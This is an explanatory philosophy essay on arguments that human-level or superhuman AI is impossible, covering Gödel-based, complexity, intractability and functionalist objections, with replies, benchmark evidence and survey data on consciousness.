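In 2026 AI companies reported new mathematical results from their systems. A reported proof is good evidence of what AI can do if independent mathematicians or proof-checking programs have confirmed it. Otherwise it is only a company's claim. All this evidence is about how well machines do mathematics, and Lucas never denied that they could be better than people at most of it.

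The theorems that machines prove cannot refute Lucas's argument. A proof-checking program works within a formal system, so every proof it accepts establishes a theorem of that system. If the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence will never be among those theorems, however many the machine proves. A machine's failure to solve a difficult problem would not support Lucas either, because the machine might just need a better program, and most people couldn't solve the problem either.

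No comparison of what people and machines have actually achieved could show that Lucas was right. Each mathematician proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a simple program can print any finite list of theorems. Gödel's theorems concern the endless list of everything a system could ever prove. Logicians often cite the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an example of a truth that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. They can prove it in a stronger system, and a computer using that system's axioms can prove it too.

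## Is human intelligence too complex to be modelled or learned?

Someone who accepts the arguments from Gödel can still expect computers to outperform people at almost everything. Two more recent arguments set much lower limits on what computers can do. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no computer will ever cope with the world as well as a person does, because nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of what brains do. Van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved mathematically that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-like behaviour. Neither argument assumes that people have souls or that brains depend on physics no computer can reproduce.

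### Skill without rules

When Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to write down human knowledge as symbols and rules. Dreyfus argued that skill does not work this way. A learner may follow a rule about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting any rule. He also thought that having a body helps us notice what matters in a situation. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith summarise his view by saying that when we put our thoughts into logical form, we state only the end product of a tiny fraction of our mental activity.

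Dreyfus was largely right about the method of programming explicit rules, and most researchers have since moved to neural networks, which learn from examples. The computer that runs a neural network follows exact instructions for adding and multiplying, but none of them is a rule about a skill such as driving. If skill also requires a body, a neural network can control a robot.

Landgrebe and Smith argue for a stronger conclusion than Dreyfus did. They intend their argument to cover neural networks and any other software that anyone might invent, and they base it on the mathematics of complex systems, whereas Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger's philosophy. Their book came out in 2022, with a second edition in 2025, and they restated the argument in an October 2026 paper.

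### Why a brain might resist modelling

The argument in the book runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI is AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the world about as well as we do.
2. The only way to engineer it is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system.
3. To write such software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
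4. The neurocognitive system is a complex system, and nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith say the same of machines with the general abilities of a crow. They also think their conclusion rules out an intelligence explosion. In their view, a machine would at first have to persuade people to help it build a better machine, and only an AGI could do that.

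"Complex" is a technical term here. In a complex system, the parts influence one another in ways that depend on context, energy flows in and out, and new kinds of behaviour can develop, so equations that fit the system now may not fit it later. Turbulence in a fluid is one of the simplest examples. A mechanical watch is complicated but not complex in this sense, and explicit equations describe what it does. Landgrebe and Smith accept that scientists can model complex systems partially and for limited purposes, but they think a machine that is to match us needs more than that, and that faster hardware would only run an inadequate model faster.

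### A gamble that grows on average and ruins almost everyone

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough tells you the same thing as looking at many cases at once. In a sealed bottle of still water, each molecule spends equal time in equal parts of the bottle over the long run, and at any moment the molecules are spread evenly through it. If someone heats or shakes the bottle, this no longer holds.

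Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across all possible players grows by 5% a round:

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going will get about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each turns $100 into $90. The growth that this player experiences per round is

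√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. After a hundred rounds, the average wealth of players who each started with $100 is about $13,150, but the typical player has about 52 cents. A few enormously lucky players keep the average up.

A learning system adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training examples. Low error on those examples is a good reason to expect few errors later only if the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always differ from the earlier ones. What someone says next in a conversation, for example, depends on who is talking and on everything they have said so far. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past behaviour could be adequate for training.

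The gamble suggests that this does not follow, because it is non-ergodic and yet two lines of arithmetic describe it exactly. A machine that had learned only from players with between $50 and $200 might fail when a player's wealth fell to 52 cents. A machine that had learned from the ratio between each round's wealth and the next would still work, because it would still see 1.5 and 0.6 equally often. Whether a machine can cope with change therefore depends partly on what it tracks. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack regularities like these. But then their argument rests on the claim that intelligent behaviour has too few stable patterns to learn from, which non-ergodicity does not establish.

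Their statistical point is also too weak to establish their conclusion. When the distribution of its data changes, a learning system is no longer guaranteed to do well, but it may still do well.

People also learn from a limited past. Pedestrians visiting a country where cars drive on the other side of the road tend to look the wrong way before crossing. Yet people often cope well with new conditions, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as this ability to respond suitably without preparation. As materialists, they must think that the ability comes from something physical in the brain, produced by evolution and experience. Both worked only with past conditions. If they can produce a brain that copes with new conditions, then changing conditions alone do not stop a physical system from learning to cope.

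They could answer that the brain manages this because it is itself a complex system and needs no model, whereas a computer can only run models. That is a real difference, but it shifts the argument from ergodicity to whether people could get a good enough model into a computer.

### Impossible in which sense?

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is mathematically impossible, which they distinguish from technically or physically impossible. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot achieve it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone shows that nobody could find a solution. Their example of mathematical impossibility is an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether it will stop.

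In the October paper they make a milder claim, as part of their reply to the argument from Deutsch's principle. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict what happens in an open environment. This point is weak, because a living brain also follows a single course of events and does not predict everything around it. If engineers connected an exact simulation of someone's brain to cameras, microphones and a body, it would respond to new situations as that person would, which is all that the definition of AGI requires.

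Landgrebe and Smith then concede that simulability in principle is compatible with what they call the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". On this version of their view, a program with human-level intelligence might exist in the abstract, but no one could find it, however much time or money they had. They would then be denying only that human-level machine intelligence is possible in practice.

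They do not always keep to this version, since they also write that processes which cannot be mathematically modelled are not computable. If "cannot" means that no model exists, they have not shown that none does. If it means that people will never find the model, the statement is false under the standard definition of "computable", which requires only that some Turing machine can do the task, even if nobody knows which one.

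In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) had made a similar criticism of the book. He splits the fourth premise into two claims: that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, and that no mathematics ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support only the first. He points out how often they call something impossible with "existing" mathematics or for any "known" type of model. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof like the one for the halting problem, which supposes that some algorithm solves the problem and derives a contradiction.

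Landgrebe and Smith give reasons to doubt that new mathematics will make it possible to model human intelligence. They say it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic about physics. He also rejects their comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine, because well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but nobody has found a law that rules out AGI.

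### Does anyone need a perfect model of a brain?

Their claim about practical possibility could still be true. Probably nobody will ever measure the state of every particle in a living brain. This matters only if the second premise is true, that engineers can reach AGI only by emulating the human neurocognitive system.

Rapaport denies that human intelligence is too complex to be modelled or learned. He thinks most AI researchers want to reproduce what people can do and do not care whether the machine does it the way a brain does. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He also credits his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro with observing that human intelligence covers a range, so a machine only has to fall within that range and need not duplicate a particular person.

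Landgrebe and Smith set a far higher standard. They say that to explain the relation between mind and body well enough, we would have to understand every cell, and every part of a cell, that contributes to consciousness. But any two people differ in countless details at that level, and both can follow a recipe or settle an argument. Most of those details must therefore be unnecessary for intelligence in general, even if they help explain why one person is better at settling arguments than the other.

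A more serious worry is that small errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially. For example, two weather simulations that start almost identically will show quite different weather after a few weeks. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that any approximation of a complex system must fail.

An emulation of you with growing errors would fail to predict what you will do, but it could drift away from your behaviour without becoming any less intelligent than you are. If you had slept badly last night, you would also be having different thoughts now, and they might be no worse. Similarly, a weather simulation that has drifted away from the real weather still contains plausible storms. The emulation argument needs only approximate patterns of behaviour, and growing errors do not obviously destroy those.

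Rapaport adds that people also have to act on incomplete models of the world. He follows the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote that anyone who tried to take account of every detail would be too overwhelmed to act. Landgrebe and Smith demand that driverless cars have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". No human driver has ever met that standard, and a more sensible test would be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than we do.

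Landgrebe and Smith also claim that people cannot engineer complex systems that are not machines in their sense to obtain a new sort of nonhuman intelligence. If so, growing a mind in a laboratory would be as hopeless as programming one. Yet people often make complex systems that they cannot model. Bakers were using yeast thousands of years before anybody knew what it was. Similarly, engineers who train a neural network set up a process that produces a program nobody wrote or fully understands. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a network is still only a partial model. That is true, but we have to test a partial model to find out whether it can be good enough.

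### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Chatbots already count against one of Landgrebe and Smith's claims. In a passage Rapaport quotes from their book, they say it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for training a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same year the book came out. Chatbots still make mistakes that no sensible person would, but they respond appropriately in many conversations, on subjects nobody prepared them for individually. This matters more because they also describe mastery of language as sufficient for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith now treat language models as partial models that mostly get syntax right, which understates what these systems do.

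Their criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their systems, is better supported. SWE-bench Verified asks a system to fix real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because their training data had included them. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, leading models at first solved about 23% of the problems, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

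Not all of this supports Landgrebe and Smith. Correct answers to some of the flawed problems were marked wrong, which would make a system look worse than it was. They acknowledge that the newer test is also harder, and they accept that bad tests cannot show AGI to be impossible.

But they predict that machines will fail tests that use material the systems have not met in training, provided that testers keep renewing the material and stop companies from tuning their systems to the test. Machines will fail, they say, because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

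ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, released it in March 2026. A player enters a small game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, revised in April 2026, the best AI system at that time scored 0.5% on games that were not public.

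In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for a newer model, which differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models' scores.

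Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the reason Landgrebe and Smith give for their prediction. To win an unfamiliar game, a model has to respond to a long series of new moves and results. They could reply that the games are not continually renewed and that companies may have practised on similar ones. The large gap between the harnesses also somewhat supports their complaint that scores partly measure the test's set-up. And a game with fixed rules is not a complex system in their terms. Someone good at such games might still be useless at calming a frightened patient, and the foundation itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

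This last reply protects the prediction, but if only an environment without stable rules counts, Landgrebe and Smith need to say what a machine would have to do in such an environment to pass. The standard also has to be one that ordinary people meet.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer what Landgrebe and Smith lack, a mathematical proof. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program with human-like behaviour is possible in principle. But they don't think this is worth much. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that flying pigs are possible in principle too. What they claim to have proved is that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable.

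A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that does not grow too fast as the problem gets bigger. If *n* measures the size of the problem, growth like *n*<sup>2</sup> is acceptable, but 2<sup>*n*</sup> is too fast. When *n* is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish *n*<sup>2</sup> steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

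The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution called D. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

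Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing. The description of s has length n, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink, though not too quickly, as situations get more complicated. If 50 out of 1,000 possible replies to a question were human-like, guessing would succeed 5% of the time, and a program that succeeded 5.1% of the time might be good enough.

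Van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia other advantages. The data contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real problem must be at least as hard as Ingenia's, since real engineers have none of these advantages.

To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, they connect it with another called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem you receive examples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The proof then goes like this:

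1. Suppose that some learning method solves Ingenia's problem in a reasonable time.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
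5. The method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance in a reasonable time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no such method.

More exactly, both problems are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it, so the result depends on that assumption.

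NP-hardness also concerns worst cases. If the assumption is right, no fast method solves *every* version of the problem, but many versions may still be easy. Sudoku on grids of unlimited size is NP-hard, for example, but a huge grid with only one empty square is easy to complete.

Van Rooij and colleagues call any AI that people build in the next few decades a "decoy" that may look human-like but will behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. They argue that systems seem to approach human behaviour only because nobody has tested them strictly enough.

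### Human behaviour or any behaviour at all

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes meaning during the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 they give the learning method examples that have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on these examples, and then it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance. For the proof to work, the method must succeed on every distribution that an efficient process could generate. No method can do that, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, because some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples.

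Guerzhoy shows the mistake by applying the proof to other tasks. Its mathematics doesn't refer to people, so we could also use it to "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to recognise what is in the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Machines have been doing this since 2012. We could even "prove" the same about telling dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels and comparing the result with a threshold.

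Learning is possible in such cases because the data has structure. In photographs, neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and a cat looks much the same on the left of the picture as on the right. Engineers designed the networks that first did well on ImageNet to take advantage of this. A learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others is called its inductive bias. A bias that suits the data can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable, but may be useless on other data.

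Within a few years, a child learns to speak and behave like the people nearby, from far fewer examples than a language model gets. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that children manage this because of what they inherit, and that is probably right. But then what children inherit gives them an inductive bias that suits human behaviour. The same child would never learn to predict the output of a good encryption program, however many examples it saw, but that doesn't show that children can't learn to talk.

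Van Rooij and colleagues require Ingenia only to beat random guesses by a small margin, and they say that existing systems fail to do even that. Such a low bar makes their conclusion harder to believe. Almost every random string of letters is a hopeless reply to a question about how to boil an egg, but a chatbot's reply is usually one that a person might give. This does not strictly refute the theorem, which is about what happens as situations become more complicated without limit, but it does suggest that human behaviour is not among the worst cases.

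Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof. People with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including an encryption program, so perhaps some human behaviour is unlearnable after all. He replies that such behaviour would be much easier to learn if the machine's data included the written working. If the data left out the working, or a secret key the person was using, the problem would be unnatural, and another human could not predict the result either.

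Van Rooij and colleagues have a partial answer. According to Guerzhoy, they consider it important that D is not completely arbitrary, since some efficient process must be able to generate it. He replies that this restriction is far too weak, because an efficient process can also generate gibberish that no person would utter. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published their proof, accepted his objection for publication in 2026, but they do not seem to have published a fuller answer.

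Guerzhoy says that proving machines can't learn human behaviour would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. A proof that they can would require the same description, and he does not claim to have shown that they can.

Even a repaired proof would not rule out other routes. Ingenia learns only from what people do in various situations. Someone who emulated a brain would also have information about what goes on inside it, and the theorem does not address how much that would help. A machine also does not have to be human-like to be highly capable. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they would be poor imitations of one because they play moves that no person would think of.

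Van Rooij and colleagues nonetheless conclude that making human-level minds is intractable, without limiting this to learning from behaviour. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues against the view that no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language. The Earth is a physical system and it produced us, so anyone who holds that view must accept either that NP-hard problems have fast solutions or that our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner believe the first.

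Shulman and Bostrom called the accident Hard Intelligence. But it is easier to give up the claim that making such beings is intractable than to accept either of Guerzhoy's options. Evolution produced people without having to solve Ingenia's problem, since it had no examples of human behaviour to copy.

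## Does the possibility depend on functionalism?

Van Rooij and her colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation, and Chalmers expects a brain emulation to be about as intelligent as the brain itself. Both positions sound like functionalism, which many philosophers reject, especially as an account of consciousness. If superintelligence were possible only under functionalism, those philosophers would all have a reason to deny that it is possible.

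### Defining a state by what it does

Functionalists think that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified account in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire for the pain to stop. Pain also causes wincing or moaning, unless the person has a stronger desire to keep quiet. In humans, activity in certain nerve fibres may play this role. On this account, if something in an android played the same role, the android would be in pain too.

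Behaviourists tried to define mental states by behaviour alone. This failed because what people do depends on several mental states at once. Someone who believes it is about to rain will usually take an umbrella, but may leave it at home if he enjoys singing in the rain.

In the 1960s Putnam proposed that a creature with a mind is like a Turing machine. A table of rules describes everything such a machine does, and each rule has this form:

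If the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>.

A vending machine is far too simple to have a mind, but it shows how a table can define a state. Suppose that a machine sells drinks for £2 and accepts £1 and £2 coins:

| | Someone inserts £1 | Someone inserts £2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Gives nothing and goes into B | Gives a drink and stays in A |
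| **State B** | Gives a drink and goes into A | Gives a drink and £1 change, and goes into A |

State B is the state the machine enters when it receives £1 in A, and in which another £1 produces a drink. We might describe B as "remembering £1", but the table defines it without that phrase. The table also defines A and B together, since each row mentions the other state. Someone who knew only that £1 had gone in could not predict whether a drink would come out, just as someone who knew only that a man expected rain could not predict whether he would take an umbrella.

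Putnam thought that the table for a mind would give probabilities rather than certainties. A bigger difficulty is that the vending machine is in only one state at a time, whereas a person can be thirsty, in pain and worried about money all at once. Most functionalists now use a method that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1972. They take everything a psychological theory claims about mental states, join it into one long sentence, and replace the name of each state with a variable. The simplified theory of pain then becomes:

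∃x∃y∃z∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z and w, and x tends to cause wincing or moaning)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The letter x stands for pain, y for the belief that something is wrong, z for the desire for the pain to stop, and w for anxiety, but the sentence contains no words for mental states. Any creature whose inner states fit the whole pattern has those four states. A serious theory would need a much longer sentence, because this one barely distinguishes anxiety from the desire.

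### How much the material matters

The table for the vending machine doesn't specify what the machine is made of, so a clockwork device, an electronic one or a person handing out lemonade could follow it. Philosophers call the idea that one kind of state can occur in different materials *multiple realizability*.

Even a nonphysical state could play the role of pain if it had the right causes and effects. Functionalism is therefore compatible with the kind of dualism in which the soul acts on the body, though most functionalists are materialists who think only physical states actually play these roles.

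How many materials could play a mental state's functional role depends on how much detail the role includes. Some functionalists take the roles from common sense, and others from scientific psychology. The common-sense role of pain requires so little that many different materials might play it. A scientific theory might add how quickly pain spreads, how morphine dulls it and how it changes with lack of sleep.

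Neurons respond to alcohol, hormones and lack of oxygen, and they alter their connections as we learn. According to Chalmers, Greenfield thought that uploading a brain to a computer would be very difficult because neurons adapt to new situations and are not fixed components. An engineer could build an artificial neuron that imitated any one of these behaviours, but perhaps only a real neuron does everything that neurons do. If the roles that define our mental states include that much detail, a functionalist has to agree in practice with those who say that minds need living brains.

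This objection is much stronger for consciousness than for problem-solving. How pain feels might depend on some chemical detail that silicon cannot reproduce. But chess programs beat every human player without reproducing the brain's chemistry.

### Three claims with one name

People who argue about functionalism and AI can have any of three claims in mind:

- **Capability.** Any system with the right organisation can solve the problems we solve, whatever its material.
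- **Thought and understanding.** Any system whose states play the right roles really thinks and understands.
- **Consciousness.** Any system whose states play the right roles has experiences.

Few people dispute the first claim in this form. A proof is correct whether a person or a computer wrote it. Searle and Ross deny the second claim. The third has more opponents, including some who accept the second.

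In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) explains why consciousness seems to be a separate question from intelligence. If we knew everything about a system's physical structure, we could work out how it behaves and functions, and he thinks that would tell us whether it was alive and whether it was intelligent. But we might still not know what it was like to be that system, or whether it was like anything at all, and we have no "consciousness meter" to check. So a person can consistently think that machines will outdo us at everything and never feel anything.

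One can also accept the first claim without taking a view on the third. The neuroscientist Christof Koch does this in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his 2015 review of Bostrom's book in Scientific American. He writes that there is "no discernible principle" that would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any living person. He points out that no law of nature makes humans as intelligent as they could be, and thinks the same holds for machines. This argument does not rely on a theory of consciousness. He also asks whether feeling something would change what an AI did, and leaves the question open.

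The answer to Koch's question could connect the third claim to the first. If nobody could write a great novel without having had experiences, and only living things have experiences, then no computer could write a great novel. A theory that restricts consciousness to living things therefore limits what computers can do only if some tasks require consciousness, and that premise needs its own defence.

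### Neither necessary nor sufficient

The argument from functionalism to machine minds is short:

1. Anything with the right causal organisation has a mind.
2. Some artefact could have the right causal organisation.
3. So some artefact could have a mind.

If functionalism is false, the first premise is false and the argument fails. But the conclusion could still be true. If Anna is in Paris, she is in France, but she could leave Paris without leaving France.

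The conclusion is also about minds. The first premise is not needed to show only that a machine could outperform us, because such a machine need not have a mind.

Even if superintelligence requires a mind, it could be possible without functionalism being true. Suppose that only living brain tissue can think. Then no silicon chip could be superintelligent in the mental sense, but Bostrom's definition also allows for brain tissue grown in a laboratory. To rule out every artefact, a critic would have to hold, as Ross does, that no physical process can think, and also that no artefact could acquire whatever nonphysical thing does the thinking.

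The truth of functionalism would not be enough to show that superintelligence is possible either, because the second premise might be false. Penrose could accept functionalism and still deny that computers can think, since he holds that no program can duplicate what the brain does. Landgrebe and Smith could accept it and say that nobody will ever discover the right organisation. A dualist could accept it and say that only a soul plays the necessary roles in human beings.

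A functionalist might also think that machines can match us but not far exceed us, since functionalism, like the emulation argument, implies nothing about intelligence above the human level.

Chalmers says that his argument for superintelligence does not depend on equating intelligence with information-processing. He says it would still succeed if we equated intelligence with understanding, because emulation would give us machines with human-level understanding. But Searle would deny that an emulation understands anything. Unlike the original, this version of the argument therefore needs the second functionalist claim, or something close to it.

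### What the rival theories imply

*Identity theorists* hold that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. If pain is activity in certain nerve fibres, then a creature without such fibres cannot feel pain, even if it has some other state with the same causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory also seems to imply that creatures with brains unlike ours cannot share our beliefs and desires. Functionalists call this species chauvinism, though some philosophers argue that the theory is more inclusive than it looks.

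*Biological naturalism* is Searle's view that brains produce consciousness as stomachs produce digestion. In his view, a computer that simulates a brain will not think, just as one that simulates a stomach will not digest a pizza. His Chinese room example is meant to show this. He accepts that an artefact could think if it had the same power to cause thought that brains have, but he denies that running a program would by itself give it that power.

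The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects consciousness with biology. According to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay arguing that consciousness is a property of living systems rather than of computation. He concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely. This conclusion does not rule out artificial consciousness, nor does it address how intelligent machines could become.

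*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, connects consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much more a system's parts determine the system's own past and future states together than they would separately. A camera sensor may have millions of light detectors, but they barely affect one another, so the sensor as a whole has almost no Φ. The parts of a brain, by contrast, affect one another constantly.

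*AI and Consciousness* says the theory implies that some current AI systems are already at least a little conscious. But Φ depends on a machine's physical circuits, not its program, so a computer might simulate a brain perfectly and still have far less Φ than the brain. This conflicts with functionalism, because two systems could be organised alike at the level of the program but differ in consciousness.

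The table adds the two forms of dualism. "Not ruled out" means only that the theory gives no reason to think machines could not do it.

| Theory | Could a machine outperform us? | Could it understand? | Could it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Not ruled out | Yes, if its states play the right roles | Yes, if its states play the right roles |
| Identity theory | Not ruled out | Apparently only if it has brain states like ours | Apparently only if it has brain states like ours |
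| Biological naturalism | Not ruled out | Searle: not just by running a program | Searle: not just by running a program. Seth: unlikely, because consciousness belongs to living things |
| Integrated information theory | Not ruled out | The theory does not settle this | Yes, if its circuits have enough Φ |
| Property dualism | Not ruled out, if physical causes fully explain behaviour | Depends on whether understanding requires experience | Yes, if experiences accompany the right organisation, as Chalmers thinks |
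| Interactionist dualism | Ruled out only if no artefact can do what the soul does | Not without a soul, if understanding is the soul's work | Not without a soul |

The theories disagree most about consciousness and least about performance.

Consciousness may also require very little intelligence. Global workspace theory is perhaps the leading scientific theory of consciousness, according to *AI and Consciousness*. It holds that information becomes conscious when many specialised parts of a system can use it at once. In 2017 the theory's best-known advocate, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, and two colleagues argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes. Such a car could still be unable to do anything except drive.

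### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a machine could be conscious is based on a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace your brain. In Chalmers's version, a tiny robot attaches itself to one of your neurons, learns to respond to every input exactly as the neuron does, and then replaces it. Other robots do the same until no neurons are left. The result is a *functional duplicate* of your brain, in which some artificial part does the work of each original part. At every stage you behave exactly as you would have otherwise, so you keep telling people that you are conscious.

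Either your consciousness vanishes suddenly at some point, or it fades gradually, or it stays.

If your consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one particular part must have made the difference. Suppose the surgeons went back and replaced that part in ten smaller steps. Your consciousness would then either fade over those steps or vanish at one of them, and the surgeons could divide that step again. In the end, either your consciousness fades or replacing a single neuron, or a piece of one, takes you from full consciousness to none. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

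If your consciousness faded, your experience would at some point be much poorer than before. You might see only in black and white, for instance, but you would still praise the colours of a sunset and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. You would be badly wrong about your own experience, though your mind would otherwise be working normally. Chalmers finds this implausible too and concludes that your consciousness would almost certainly remain.

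He infers that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. He thinks a simulation of a conscious system would itself be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness is different, since a simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet.

Someone who thinks that consciousness is biological can reply that your reports are worthless as evidence, because the robots will make you say "I can see the red perfectly well" whether or not you can. The argument therefore depends on how unlikely it is that you could be so wrong about your own experience. People are sometimes that wrong. For example, some people blinded by certain kinds of brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers could answer that their thinking is impaired, whereas yours would be working as well as ever.

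The biological side has a better reply, which compares consciousness to life. If surgeons replaced every cell in your body with a nonliving device that did the same job, you would stop being alive, probably at no exact moment and without any change in your behavior. If consciousness depends on being alive, it is not so strange that it would fade in the same way.

The biological theorist can also deny that the operation is possible. Chalmers explicitly assumes that a device could replicate everything that matters about a neuron. If that includes all of the neuron's chemistry, the robots would have to build new neurons, and the patient would still have a living brain at the end.

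In his reply to his critics, Chalmers accepts that fading consciousness is strange but not logically impossible. He also says that the argument shows at most that if a brain is conscious, a functional duplicate of it is conscious too, and that it doesn't explain why either of them is. This lets him combine the argument with dualism. He thinks that the right organisation always brings experience with it, but not that having an experience is just being in a state with a certain role, so he is not a functionalist about consciousness in the strict sense.

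For superintelligence in the capability sense, it doesn't matter who is right, because the argument assumes that the patient's behaviour stays the same. A mathematician whose consciousness had faded away completely would still prove theorems at her usual rate.

### What philosophers and AI researchers believe

Functionalism is the most popular theory of consciousness among philosophers, but most of them do not accept it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* covers 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020. Of the 1,020 whose answers on theories of consciousness counted, 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% identity theory, 8% panpsychism (the view that consciousness is present throughout nature) and 5% eliminativism (the view that consciousness, as we usually think of it, doesn't exist), while 29% gave some other answer. The total exceeds 100% because people could choose more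 than one theory.

The same survey asked which groups of things have some conscious members. Of 1,092 philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. For AI systems that existed then, two years before ChatGPT, the figures were 3% and 82%. The view that some future AI will be conscious had more support than functionalism. This suggests that some philosophers expect conscious machines without being functionalists, although the two questions did not have exactly the same respondents.

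When PhilPapers asked 1,016 philosophers about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 54% said that the person would die and 27% that the person would survive. Some of the 54% may think that the emulation would be a conscious person, but a different one, so the result doesn't show that 54% think it would be unconscious.

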